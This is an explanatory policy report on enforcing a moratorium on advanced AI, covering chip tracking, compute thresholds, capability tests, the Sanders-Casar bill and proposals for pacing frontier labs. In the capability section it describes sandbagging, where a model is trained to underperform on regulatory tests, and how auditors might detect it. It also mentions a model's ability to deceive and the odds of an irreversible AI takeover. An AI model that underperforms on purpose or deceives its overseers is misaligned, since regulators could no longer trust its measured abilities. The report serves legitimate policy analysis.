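# What a government must know to enforce a moratorium on advanced AI: chip owners, data-centre tenants and advanced models

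## What a moratorium would stop and what a government must know first

A moratorium on advanced AI is a legally binding halt, temporary or open-ended, on developing AI systems above some defined level. Governments fairly often close fisheries, ground a type of aircraft or suspend a drug trial, and the regulator usually starts with a list of the licensed boats, registered aircraft or approved trials. The equivalent lists for advanced AI are incomplete at best, and private companies hold most of the information.

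An order to stop has to specify people, machines and activities. To enforce a law against training models above a certain size, an official needs to know which buildings hold enough chips to train such a model, who currently controls those chips, and what they are being used for. The name of an AI company provides only part of this information, because a company that trains a model may own neither the building nor the chips.

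### Training, inference and the size of a run

An AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, is a very large set of numbers called parameters. During training, which takes weeks or months, a program repeatedly feeds the model text and other data, measures how far off its predictions are, and adjusts the parameters slightly. Developers then adjust the parameters further to teach the model to follow instructions or work through long tasks, a stage called post-training. Running the finished model to answer a user is called inference, and it does not change the parameters.

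A halt can apply to training, post-training or inference, and *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) treats the power to restrict each as a separate capacity. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that favours a halt. They point out that if dangerous systems already exist, rules about training come too late, and the authorities have to control inference. Training and inference also overlap. Developers let a model attempt thousands of tasks, grade the attempts and train on the good ones. The attempts are inference, so a data centre that seems to be running a finished model may be producing training data for the next one.

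Both kinds of work run on AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100 and Google's TPU, which do huge numbers of multiplications at the same time. One chip is far too slow to train a large model, so operators connect thousands of them over a fast network to form a cluster that works like a single machine.

The unit for measuring all this is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOP per second gives the speed of a chip or cluster, and total FLOP gives the size of a training run. A common rule of thumb puts a run at six FLOP for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or a fragment of one:

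total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens of text takes about 10^25 FLOP. An H100 peaks at roughly 10^15 FLOP per second in the number format common in training, and large runs get perhaps 40 per cent of that. At that rate, one chip would need about 290,000 days. One thousand chips would need about nine and a half months, ten thousand about a month, and a hundred thousand about three days. Clusters of very different sizes can therefore exceed the same legal limit on total FLOP, so an enforcer has to track how long chips run as well as how many there are.

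### One chip, from the factory to a model

Nvidia designs the H100 but owns no chip factories, so the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes it. TSMC's production records show how many wafers it processed for each client and how many working chips came out. Nvidia's sales records show which firms bought its chips, but many of those firms are server makers and distributors, not the eventual users.

A server maker such as Dell or Supermicro then mounts the chip in a machine, typically with seven others, and keeps the serial number and the delivery address. The buyer might be a cloud company, an AI developer, or a finance vehicle set up to own chips and lease them out. It will have an invoice and an entry in its asset register, and a bank that lent against the hardware may also have records of it. If the buyer sells the server on, the manufacturer may have no record of the new owner.

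The operator of the data centre that houses the server knows how much electricity each customer uses, who pays for the space and who enters the building. Where customers bring their own equipment, however, the operator may not know which chips are in a locked cage. A cloud provider that rents out computing time knows the tenant's billing account and the hours used, but only as much about the tenant's identity as it has chosen to ask. The tenant can also sublet to someone else. Only the developer has a full record of what the chip did: the code, the training logs, the saved copies of the model and the test results.

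TSMC could count the H100s it has made but could not name any model trained on them. The developers who could name those models often could not give the serial numbers of the chips they rent, and no party in between has reason to combine the records. Each resale adds another transaction to reconstruct. Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacle to tracing past and future shipments through manufacturers and distributors, and they urge governments to start soon because delay will make the job harder.

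### The proposals of 2026

In March 2023, more than a thousand business leaders and scientists signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not. Three years later, a similar request came from inside the AI companies.

Employees of frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July 2026. It had over 1,200 signatures within a day and 1,386 by September. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces an early tally of 546 names from Anthropic (about a tenth of its staff), 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, and notes that Elon Musk's xAI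 was conspicuously missing. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies, and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said his firm had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The signatories asked the US government to support international work on technical and institutional tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI takes over more of AI research. Pacing means slowing frontier development without necessarily stopping it. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories did not ask any company to slow down immediately. A policy analyst who had talked to many of them told her that they did not want a pause. They also did not specify the tools or propose a threshold. They assume that the world cannot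 currently slow the whole frontier even if it decides to.

Amodei has since become more specific. In September he urged companies to slow down, and other major developers backed him (White, *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*). His second essay on the subject proposes principles for legislation, which include a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI, and outside evaluators who work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

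Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence, broadly AI that outperforms people across most tasks or could overthrow human control, and temporarily pause work on advanced systems below that level. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reported from the official summary that "advanced" means trained on 10^25 or more operations. The pause would begin at once and last until a new federal AI department has its staff and rules. After that, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), developers would submit plans before they build and get approval before they release. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals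 and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. According to the same summary, the bill would also commit the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use export controls. The timing would make enforcement awkward, because the pause would bind developers before the department meant to oversee them exists.

Sanders's earlier bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres. He introduced it in the U.S. Senate on 25 March as S. 4214. The moratorium would last until Congress passes laws that expressly end it and that require, among other things, federal approval of AI products before release. A site counts as an AI data centre if its owner or operator uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. A site also counts if it can draw more than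 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or at least 20 kilowatts of power for a single server rack. An inspector can check a site's power and cooling without knowing what its computers are running.

But S. 4214 leaves existing data centres running, and their tenants could go on training whatever they liked. The 20-megawatt line is also high compared with the limit in the other bill. A site just under the line could power about 14,000 H100s, allowing 1.4 kilowatts each for the chip, its share of the server and the cooling. That is enough for a run of 10^25 FLOP in three weeks.

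The bill's reporting duties also focus on buildings. The Energy Department would publish quarterly figures for each AI data centre on water, energy, emissions, noise, wages and the financial vehicles involved in its operation. The bill does not require the department to report the number of chips, the tenants or the models, although the department could issue subpoenas and inspect sites to verify compliance. S. 4214 would also bar exports of computing hardware to countries without comparable laws if the hardware is for AI data centres or for AI work at scale, so exporters would need to know the end use.

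Neither bill is close to passing. The Associated Press considered the superintelligence ban unlikely to pass a Republican Congress (*'It doesn't take a genius to say, "slow it down"'*, Fortune, 2026). Democrats take over both houses in January (Parekh, *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, 2026), but unfinished bills lapse with the old Congress, and President Trump opposes international control of AI.

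### An order to a few named companies

The employees started from the premise that the tools are missing. A week later, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, argued in *How to pace the US frontier* that Washington could already make US companies pace frontier development and would need little time to set this up. The two claims are compatible because the employees meant a halt to the whole frontier, across countries, while the AI Futures Project meant one covering a handful of American companies.

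The group's simplest option is a temporary rule that each company use its computing power only for inference for outside customers and leave the rest idle. Auditors would only have to check whether a machine is serving a customer, not judge whether an experiment counts as safety research or as an attempt to build a stronger model. The group wants auditors to have the same access as privileged employees, though it thinks interviews with protected whistleblowers might suffice if the penalties were harsh.

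Under this design, the government needs an inventory of the chips each named company owns or rents, including those held through subsidiaries and partners. It does not need a national list of chip owners. It can check what each company declares against suppliers' invoices and landlords' leases.

Auditors would need to know a developer's largest customers and what data those customers send back, even though the company named in the rule is itself the tenant. The AI Futures Project identified a way round the rule in which an outside firm could use a developer's model to generate training data and hand the data back.

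The government needs a list of every model each company holds, including unreleased ones, and of every training run in progress on the day of the order. Without that list, if a stronger model appears six months later, the company can claim to have finished it before the order. A breakdown of how each company uses its computing power would also help. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies publish one regularly and that an independent auditor verify it. In the paper's sample disclosure, 64 per cent of a company's compute goes to research on stronger capabilities and 19 per cent to serving customers.

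A government needs the least information to enforce this halt, but the list of companies must stay accurate. The first twenty signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* work at six companies, none of which is xAI. Staff can leave a company that has been ordered to stop, found another and rent ten thousand chips for a month.

### A general domestic ban

The Sanders-Casar pause would close that gap by banning anyone in the country from training above a threshold. To enforce it, the government would need to know about every large holder of chips rather than just six or seven companies.

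A government would have to know who owns enough chips to reach the threshold in a plausible time. For a limit of 10^25 FLOP, the arithmetic above gives about a thousand H100s or fewer, which many firms that are not frontier developers could acquire. A higher cut-off for registering owners would shorten the register but miss slower runs on fewer chips. Several owners below the cut-off could also pool their chips to reach the threshold.

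Tenants are harder to track, because a developer can rent from three cloud providers under three company names and look like an ordinary customer to each. The government needs to know who is really behind each large account and to add up that party's use across providers. No chip owner or data-centre operator can supply that total alone.

The state can no longer start by asking a list of known developers what models they have. It needs a rule that developers it doesn't know about can apply to their own work, and a duty to report training runs before they start. It also has to find people who train a published model further, perhaps with far less computing power than the original training run took.

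A domestic ban would still reach much of the world's computing capacity. Almost three-quarters of advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). A determined American developer would try to rent from the rest.

### A ban that must hold against evaders and foreign states

For the measures described so far, the government could rely mostly on what companies declare, backed by audits and penalties. To enforce a halt against parties that deliberately hide what they are doing, it needs evidence that those parties do not control.

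To find undeclared owners, inspectors would take the number of chips produced, subtract those that owners have declared or verifiably scrapped, and look for the rest. If the world held ten million AI chips and the records accounted for 99 per cent of them, someone who gathered the missing 100,000 in one place could complete a 10^25 run in three days. Some critics of bans also want this starting data. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, warned against broad bans on new data centres in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, but it also recommends that BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, keep sight of sales of US chips.

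The government would need to identify the data-centre tenants behind shell companies, track American firms that rent abroad and identify foreign firms that rent in the United States. Cloud providers subject to other countries' laws hold much of that information.

Models are harder still to track, because a finished model is a file that people can copy. Barnett and colleagues warn that once a powerful model's parameters reach the public or a malicious group, it becomes very hard to prevent their use. The government would therefore have to know who holds copies of models as well as who is training them. It would also need to know something about what foreign states are training, and to let those states check American claims in return. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies had paused too. The AI Futures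 Project argues that a purely American slowdown would slow China as well, because Chinese developers would have weaker American models to copy or steal. That may gain time, but it would not show Washington what a Chinese cluster is doing.

The methods for doing this vary widely in technical readiness. Barnett and colleagues gave their highest grade for readiness, meaning no technological hurdle, to shipment tracking, data-centre inspections, compulsory reporting and whistleblower channels. They gave their lowest, meaning no working prototype, to chips that report their own location and to hardware or software that monitors what chips compute. The grades date from July 2025 and cover only technology. Even a technically simple inspection is impossible if the other state refuses entry.

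The same paper describes a halt that avoids most of these questions by stopping the production of new AI chips. Advanced chips are made in a few dozen large, fragile factories, and the paper argues that rival states could easily verify for themselves that production had stopped. A government that chose this route would have far fewer places to watch, but every chip already sold could still be used to train models.

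## Deciding which models count as advanced

Any moratorium that lets existing chips keep running needs a rule that separates forbidden work from permitted work. Legislators can base the rule on the compute that goes into a model, the model's capabilities, the size of the company behind it, or how that company uses its chips. A developer can calculate a training run's compute before it starts, and an accountant can establish the company's revenue for the previous year, but nobody can be certain what a model can do until it exists.

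### Training compute

Most laws that single out advanced models do so by training compute. The usual way to write the rule of thumb given earlier is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is total FLOP, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. When a model processes a token, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. That makes two operations, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For a model with a trillion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training data,

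C ≈ 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

At the 40 per cent efficiency assumed earlier, 100,000 H100s would need about 35 days for this.

The word "active" matters because many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. An official who entered all 671 billion parameters would get 6 × 10^25 FLOP, about 18 times the correct figure.

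An auditor can check a developer's declared training compute against its hardware. Ten thousand H100s can perform about 10^25 FLOP in a month. If a developer ran that many chips for a month but declares only a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the auditor can ask what the chips did for the other three weeks.

| Rule | Status | Threshold (total FLOP) | H100s needed to reach it in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
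| EU AI Act | In force | More than 10^25 | About 9,600 |
| California, SB 53 | In force | More than 10^26 | About 96,000 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | More than 10^26 | About 96,000 |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Introduced September 2026 | 10^25 or more | About 9,600 |
| Draft treaty, ban | Proposed 2025 | More than 10^24 | About 960 |
| Draft treaty, monitoring | Proposed 2025 | More than 10^22 | About 10 |

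The three enacted laws do not forbid anyone to train a model. Developers whose models count as advanced take on duties, mainly to publish or report information, so wrongly classifying a model as advanced leads to some needless paperwork. Under the Sanders-Casar pause, the same mistake could lead to a prison sentence.

The EU act also treats its figure as a presumption. A company that trains a model with more than 10^25 operations can argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, and the European Commission can designate a model below the line on other grounds, such as benchmark results or the number of users. That flexibility suits a reporting law, but in a moratorium it would encourage every developer to argue its case while the training run continued, unless the law made the developer wait for a decision.

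The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban new training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring from 10^22 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 exceeded the upper threshold in 2024. Scher and colleagues, who work at the same institute as Barnett, set the limit this low because nobody can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear. They would let people keep using existing models.

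### Which operations count

The formula describes the main training run, but developers now also use a great deal of computation for reinforcement learning, the graded practice described earlier. Suppose a developer trains a model with a trillion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just under a limit of 10^26. The model then generates 10 trillion tokens of attempted solutions, at two operations per parameter for each token, which adds 2 × 10^25. Training on the best tenth of them adds 6 × 10^24. The total is 1.16 × 10^26, which breaks the limit, unless generating the attempts counts as inference and is excluded, in which case the total is 9.6 × 10^25 and the developer has complied.

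California's definition expressly includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but does not mention generating training data, whereas a recital to the EU act includes synthetic data generation. A moratorium would need wording at least as broad as the EU's. Scher and colleagues admit that even their low thresholds depend on large training runs remaining the main route to stronger models. They cite OpenAI's o-series, which improved by reasoning for longer before answering, as an early sign that this may be changing.

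The same question determines how the law treats distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Training a student model with 30 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens written by a trillion-parameter teacher takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the 10^25 threshold. The teacher uses another 2 × 10^25 FLOP to write those tokens, which puts the student above the threshold if the teacher's compute counts. But the student's developer may have bought the text or collected it through hundreds of ordinary customer accounts, and an auditor who sees only the student's training logs will find a small run. New York's legislature tried to address this in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which also classed a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million.

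A developer can also try to stay under a compute threshold by splitting up the training. Training in stages helps little under a definition like California's, which adds the compute for a developer's later modifications to that of the original run. Training several models side by side is more likely to work. Ten specialist models trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP each would all stay under a threshold of 10^26, and a simple program could send each question to the right one. The ten may well perform worse than one model trained with all the compute, but a company could still try this unless the limit applied to its total training compute per year rather than to each model.

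Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are hard to regulate with a compute threshold. If the original training run counts towards the total, a student who fine-tunes a large downloaded model on one chip breaks the law. If it does not, a company can take a model trained with 10^26 FLOP and add almost 10^25 FLOP of its own while staying under the Sanders-Casar threshold. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the duties of a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. In a moratorium, the same rule would let a company add 3 × 10^25 FLOP to a 10^26 FLOP model, three times the size of the run that the Sanders-Casar bill would forbid from scratch.

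Compute thresholds have one clear advantage over capability tests. A developer can't evade a threshold by making its model perform badly, since the number of operations stays the same. But compute thresholds don't measure purpose, so a large model for driving cars could exceed the same threshold as a general one. Scher and colleagues would exempt safe, narrow uses such as self-driving, so somebody would still have to judge what a model is for.

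### How a fixed threshold decays

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a model that needs C FLOP today will need C / g^t after t years. The table shows how the requirement falls for a model that needs 10^26 FLOP at the start.

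| Years after the law passes | Compute needed at 3x a year | Compute needed at 10x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 10^23 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 10^22 |

If the legal limit stays at 10^26 FLOP, then after two years a developer can build the kind of model the legislators meant to stop with about a ninth of the permitted compute at the slower rate, or a hundredth at the faster one. A developer that uses all the permitted compute can get a model that would have taken 9 × 10^26 or 10^28 FLOP when the law passed.

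Tenfold improvement a year would be well above the historical average, but progress has never been smooth. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, roughly two years of ordinary progress. There is also some evidence that progress has sped up recently. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Performance on tasks also depends on how much compute Anthropic has, so METR's figure is not a measure of training efficiency. But if efficiency gains had also doubled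 in pace, two years of progress would fit into one, and a threefold yearly improvement would become ninefold.

A legislature can respond by lowering the threshold on a schedule or by letting an agency lower it. The EU act lets the Commission amend its figure as algorithms improve. But each cut means the government must monitor more people. At 10^26 FLOP it has to watch owners of enormous clusters, and at 10^24 anyone who can get a thousand H100s for a month. Scher and colleagues conclude that, at historical rates, any monitoring system short of a draconian one would last only a few years, because ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. Their own two-tier design would face this problem fairly soon, since a capability that now takes 10^24 FLOP would fall below their monitoring line of 10^22 in a little over four years at the slower rate and in two at the faster.

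Their remedy is to restrict the research that causes the decay. They think this is feasible because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, and because inspectors could require medium-sized training runs to use only methods from an approved list. An unfamiliar algorithm in one of those runs would then be evidence of forbidden research. They acknowledge that the idea is controversial. It would also be much harder for a government to carry out than counting operations, since a useful discovery may need only a small experiment and a few pages of notes.

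A reporting law's threshold, unlike a moratorium's, comes under pressure to rise. As chips get cheaper, more unremarkable models exceed 10^25 operations of training compute, and legislators who want reports only from the leading companies have reason to raise the figure. If a country used its reporting threshold for a moratorium, industry could ask for a higher threshold just when the moratorium required a lower one.

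### Measured capability

A law could set the level of ability at which development has to stop. Better algorithms would not weaken such a limit, and it would apply whether a developer reached it through reinforcement learning, distillation or fine-tuning a downloaded model.

The simplest measure is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a score. Single benchmarks make poor legal tests. The best models soon get nearly everything right, after which the score no longer separates them, and the questions often leak into training data. Composite indices try to get round this. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, puts models and benchmarks on one scale with a statistical method borrowed from school examinations:

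expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it. Because the method estimates all the values together, testers can replace a benchmark that has become too easy with a harder one without starting a new scale.

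The AI Futures Project suggests that the government develop the capacity to measure models with an index of this kind, including some private benchmarks to make cheating harder and perhaps focusing on risky abilities, such as automating AI research. That focus would help because no particular score on a general index marks the point at which models become dangerous. A model with a middling overall score might be excellent at finding flaws in software. Dangerous-capability tests measure such abilities directly by giving the model tasks from the field of concern, such as breaking into a practice network or guiding a novice through laboratory work. These tests take more expert labour, and a regulator needs a separate test and pass mark for each danger it has thought of.

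Whatever the test, the developer has already trained a model by the time it fails, and the government then has to control a finished file. This is why Scher and colleagues argue for stopping well before that point. Under the Sanders and Casar summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence, which gives some idea of what enforcement after training would involve. Inspectors could catch some surprises earlier by testing copies saved during training, but a copy taken before reinforcement learning may reveal little about what the finished model will be able to do.

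Developers normally want high scores, but a capability limit reverses the incentive. A company could train its model to do badly on the tests used to apply the limit, a practice known as sandbagging. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this in two ways. They could fine-tune the model on AI research tasks, since a model with a hidden ability should recover it with little training. They could also have AI systems search the company's research records for signs that it trained the model to underperform. Auditors would need deep access to the model and the company for both methods, so a law that relied on scores submitted by the developer would be easy to cheat.

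The group's marker for when to slow down sharply is "Automated Coder", the point at which companies would rather dismiss all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Its members' median forecasts for this point range from 2027 to 2030. The marker is almost useless as a legal test, because an inspector will never see a company face that choice. The group also warns that more dangerous milestones may have passed by the time everyone agrees that this one has.

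### The Sanders-Casar definitions

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act uses compute to determine which models its temporary pause covers, and capability to determine which its permanent ban covers. Its sponsors changed the wording of the ban between announcing the bill and introducing it. In the summary released with the announcement on 3 September 2026, the ban covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains, and systems that could easily be modified to do so. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published the same day by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, described the target as AI that would "surpass human intelligence".

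The two versions cover different systems. Roll Call's report on the bill explains that superintelligence usually means AI beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would only equal human reasoning. A ban on systems that match people would therefore include AGI. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If it does qualify, the permanent ban described in the summary would cover a product already on the market.

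The bill as introduced on 23 September no longer relies on matching human performance. Stan reported that it defines superintelligence as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) likewise describes a system that exceeds human ability. On paper, this removes AGI from the main definition. An official would still need to list the domains, decide how to count them and choose which humans to compare with. The choice of humans matters because a model might beat the average adult in most fields but the leading specialist in very few.

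Critics have since turned to another of the bill's bans, which covers systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and according to Reason, nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them. The first is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include the ability to deceive people, to modify its own functions, to hack into computers and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

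Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that this covers models already in use. Its best evidence is a September press release in which the sponsors said that current models can automate research to build smarter AI and can get round restrictions to hack into computers. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, but it could still ban the strongest ones on the market. A court might decide that "automate" means automating the whole research process, which would exempt some of today's models. The words "greatly accelerate" would still give a prosecutor a strong argument, especially after METR's estimate. On the text as Reason reports it, the critics have the stronger case, because the ban covers AI below superintelligence and probably some below AGI.

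The precursor list gives an enforcer six capabilities to check for but sets no threshold for any of them. It doesn't specify, for example, how often a model must deceive someone before it counts as having the capacity to deceive. The ban on possession also extends well beyond developers, since anyone with a downloaded copy of a capable open-weight model might possess a banned system. Criminal penalties apply to reckless as well as intentional violations, so a developer that starts a large training run without knowing which capabilities will emerge could risk prosecution before anyone has tested the model.

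Casar has suggested a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would target only recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI. The current bill uses that term once and never defines it. A narrower bill would have to define it, and its drafters would need to decide how much of the work a human must still do for the process to remain legal.

### Company size and spending

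Revenue and spending are easier to check than anything inside a model. California imposes its heaviest duties only on frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. New York's legislature originally required a frontier model to have used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. These two thresholds roughly agree, because a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million H100-hours, which cost some $140 million at two dollars an hour.

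A rule that applies to a whole company is hard for the company to evade. It still applies if the company splits one training run into ten, moves compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning, or gets its model to fail capability tests. Counting affiliates as part of the company prevents it from escaping the rule by moving research into a subsidiary. A rule based on size alone would also cover banks and supermarkets, so every practical version adds a condition about AI work.

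Revenue and spending tests make their most serious errors with small firms. Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by the spring of 2025 without selling a product, so a revenue test would have missed it. A spending test would have covered the company once it trained a large model, but would have missed a capable model that was cheap to train. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for DeepSeek-V3 cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Distillation and the fine-tuning of open-weight models cost even less. A spending limit also becomes outdated faster than a compute limit, because the price of each operation is falling as well as the number of operations needed.

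Exempting small firms from a moratorium encourages investors to get around it by funding a new company just below the limit. The same exemption in a reporting law spares small firms a burden and does the public little harm.

### Rules on how companies use their compute

The AI Futures Project's proposals of August 2026 largely avoid the question of what an advanced model is. The simplest of the group's four options for regulating named companies, described earlier, requires a company to use all its working compute to run inference for outside customers. This amounts to a pause, and no one has to define a model, a capability or a training run above a certain size.

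Most ways of evading a compute threshold would fail here. The company may not use its chips for reinforcement learning, distillation into a new model or a series of small training runs, and a bad test score would not help it. The group names two weaknesses. Companies could generate training data and store it until the pause ends, and their staff would keep finding ways to run existing models more efficiently. To stop customers from handing back training data, the group would also forbid companies to buy AI-generated data from outside or to train on customers' data. The law would still need to define a customer, because a subsidiary or a start-up run by former employees could rent a great deal of inference and claim to be one.

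The rule would also stop safety research that needs the companies' chips. Partly for that reason, the group treats it as a stopgap and offers a second option with two minimum shares. Companies would use, for example, at least 70 per cent of their compute for outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research. They would have to publish the results of work done under the safety share, so that auditors would not have to judge what counts as safety research. A company that used the share to make its models stronger would bear the full cost and give the results to its competitors. Code that reveals a model's design would be exempt from publication. The group would start the safety share at about 5 per cent, low enough to do no harm if companies used all of it on capabilities, and raise it once the publication rules worked.

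That leaves 5 per cent for building stronger models, and the group assumes in its projections that the published safety work helps capabilities about as much as another 5 per cent would. Even within its 5 per cent, a company with the equivalent of a million H100s could put 50,000 of them on a training run and reach 10^26 FLOP in about two months. A company that doubled its chips would also double its permitted research. The arrangement would therefore slow development without halting it. The group wants the government to adjust the shares as measured capability rises, which brings back the temptation to underperform on tests.

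A third option would allow companies to conduct AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier, so each new model would probably reach the public before it helped to build its successor. The rule would have the most effect if AI had begun to speed up its own development sharply, and little if progress stayed slow, so people who doubt that such an acceleration will happen might accept it. Enforcers would need to know when each model finished training, and auditors would have to look at what a model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. The group considers this judgement feasible after some trial and error. The date could also be hard to settle, because a developer could keep applying small rounds of reinforcement learning to a model that was nominally a year old. The law would have to specify how much change gives the model a new date.

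In the long run, the group would prefer a ceiling on risk. Several outside assessors with an employee's access would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period leads to catastrophe, and the company would have to keep the weighted average of their estimates below a limit. In the group's illustration, going at full speed from Automated Coder to AI that dominates top human experts takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, which regulation reduces to around 40 per cent. With three frontier companies, the group puts the permitted risk at roughly 1 per cent per company per month. These figures are consistent if the transition still takes 18 months, because three companies make 54 company-months, over which a monthly risk of 0.94 per cent compounds to 40 per cent. If regulation slowed the transition, the monthly ceiling would have to be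 lower because there would be more months of exposure.

The group draws a comparison with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. It concedes that existing assessments do not produce such figures and that companies would press assessors to find their models safe. A government could also pressure assessors in order to punish a company it disliked. A fixed share of compute is less open to both kinds of pressure, because an auditor can compare it with the usage logs.

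A government that had to act within weeks would need to make the fewest judgements under the 100 per cent rule, but that rule binds only the companies on the list. A compute threshold would have to cover everyone else, and it should be set low enough to allow for a year or two of decay and worded to include reinforcement learning and synthetic data. Capability tests could then identify advanced models that fell below the threshold, provided that somebody knew those models existed.

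## Learning which models exist and which are being trained

Governments get most of their information about advanced models from developers' announcements, and developers usually announce a model when they are ready to sell it. By then, their staff may have been using it for months. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it to the public. To enforce a moratorium, a government would need to know about a model much earlier, preferably before training starts.

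### What a developer would report

Before training, the developer would file a plan that names the chips and data centres, the start and end dates, the number of active parameters and tokens, and the compute set aside for reinforcement learning. If the run starts from an existing model, the plan would name that too. The regulator can then calculate the total FLOP and decide whether the run is legal. The plan should also state whether the developer intends to release the model, since some models are never launched.

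During training, the developer would report how much compute it had used compared with its plan, test results from saved copies of the model, and any incidents. These reports would catch a run that starts legally and continues past the limit. After training, the developer would report the total compute used, who holds copies of the parameters, and what staff use the model for. It must keep reporting for as long as the model exists, because it can train the model further or use it to train another.

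Companies can supply the opening list of models described earlier without handing over any parameters. A standard program turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, called a hash, and changing a single parameter produces a completely different hash. Each company would file the hashes of all its models on the first day. If a company later claimed that a model predated the order, an auditor could compare the model's hash with those on file.

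### Checking the reports

At the efficiency assumed earlier, one H100 does about 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. Suppose a company's cloud invoices and its own cluster records add up to 100 million H100-hours in a quarter. It declares 35 million hours for a legal training run and 50 million for customer traffic. The other 15 million hours are enough for 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than double the Sanders-Casar limit. Failed jobs and idle machines will explain some of that time, but the company should have to show which hours those were.

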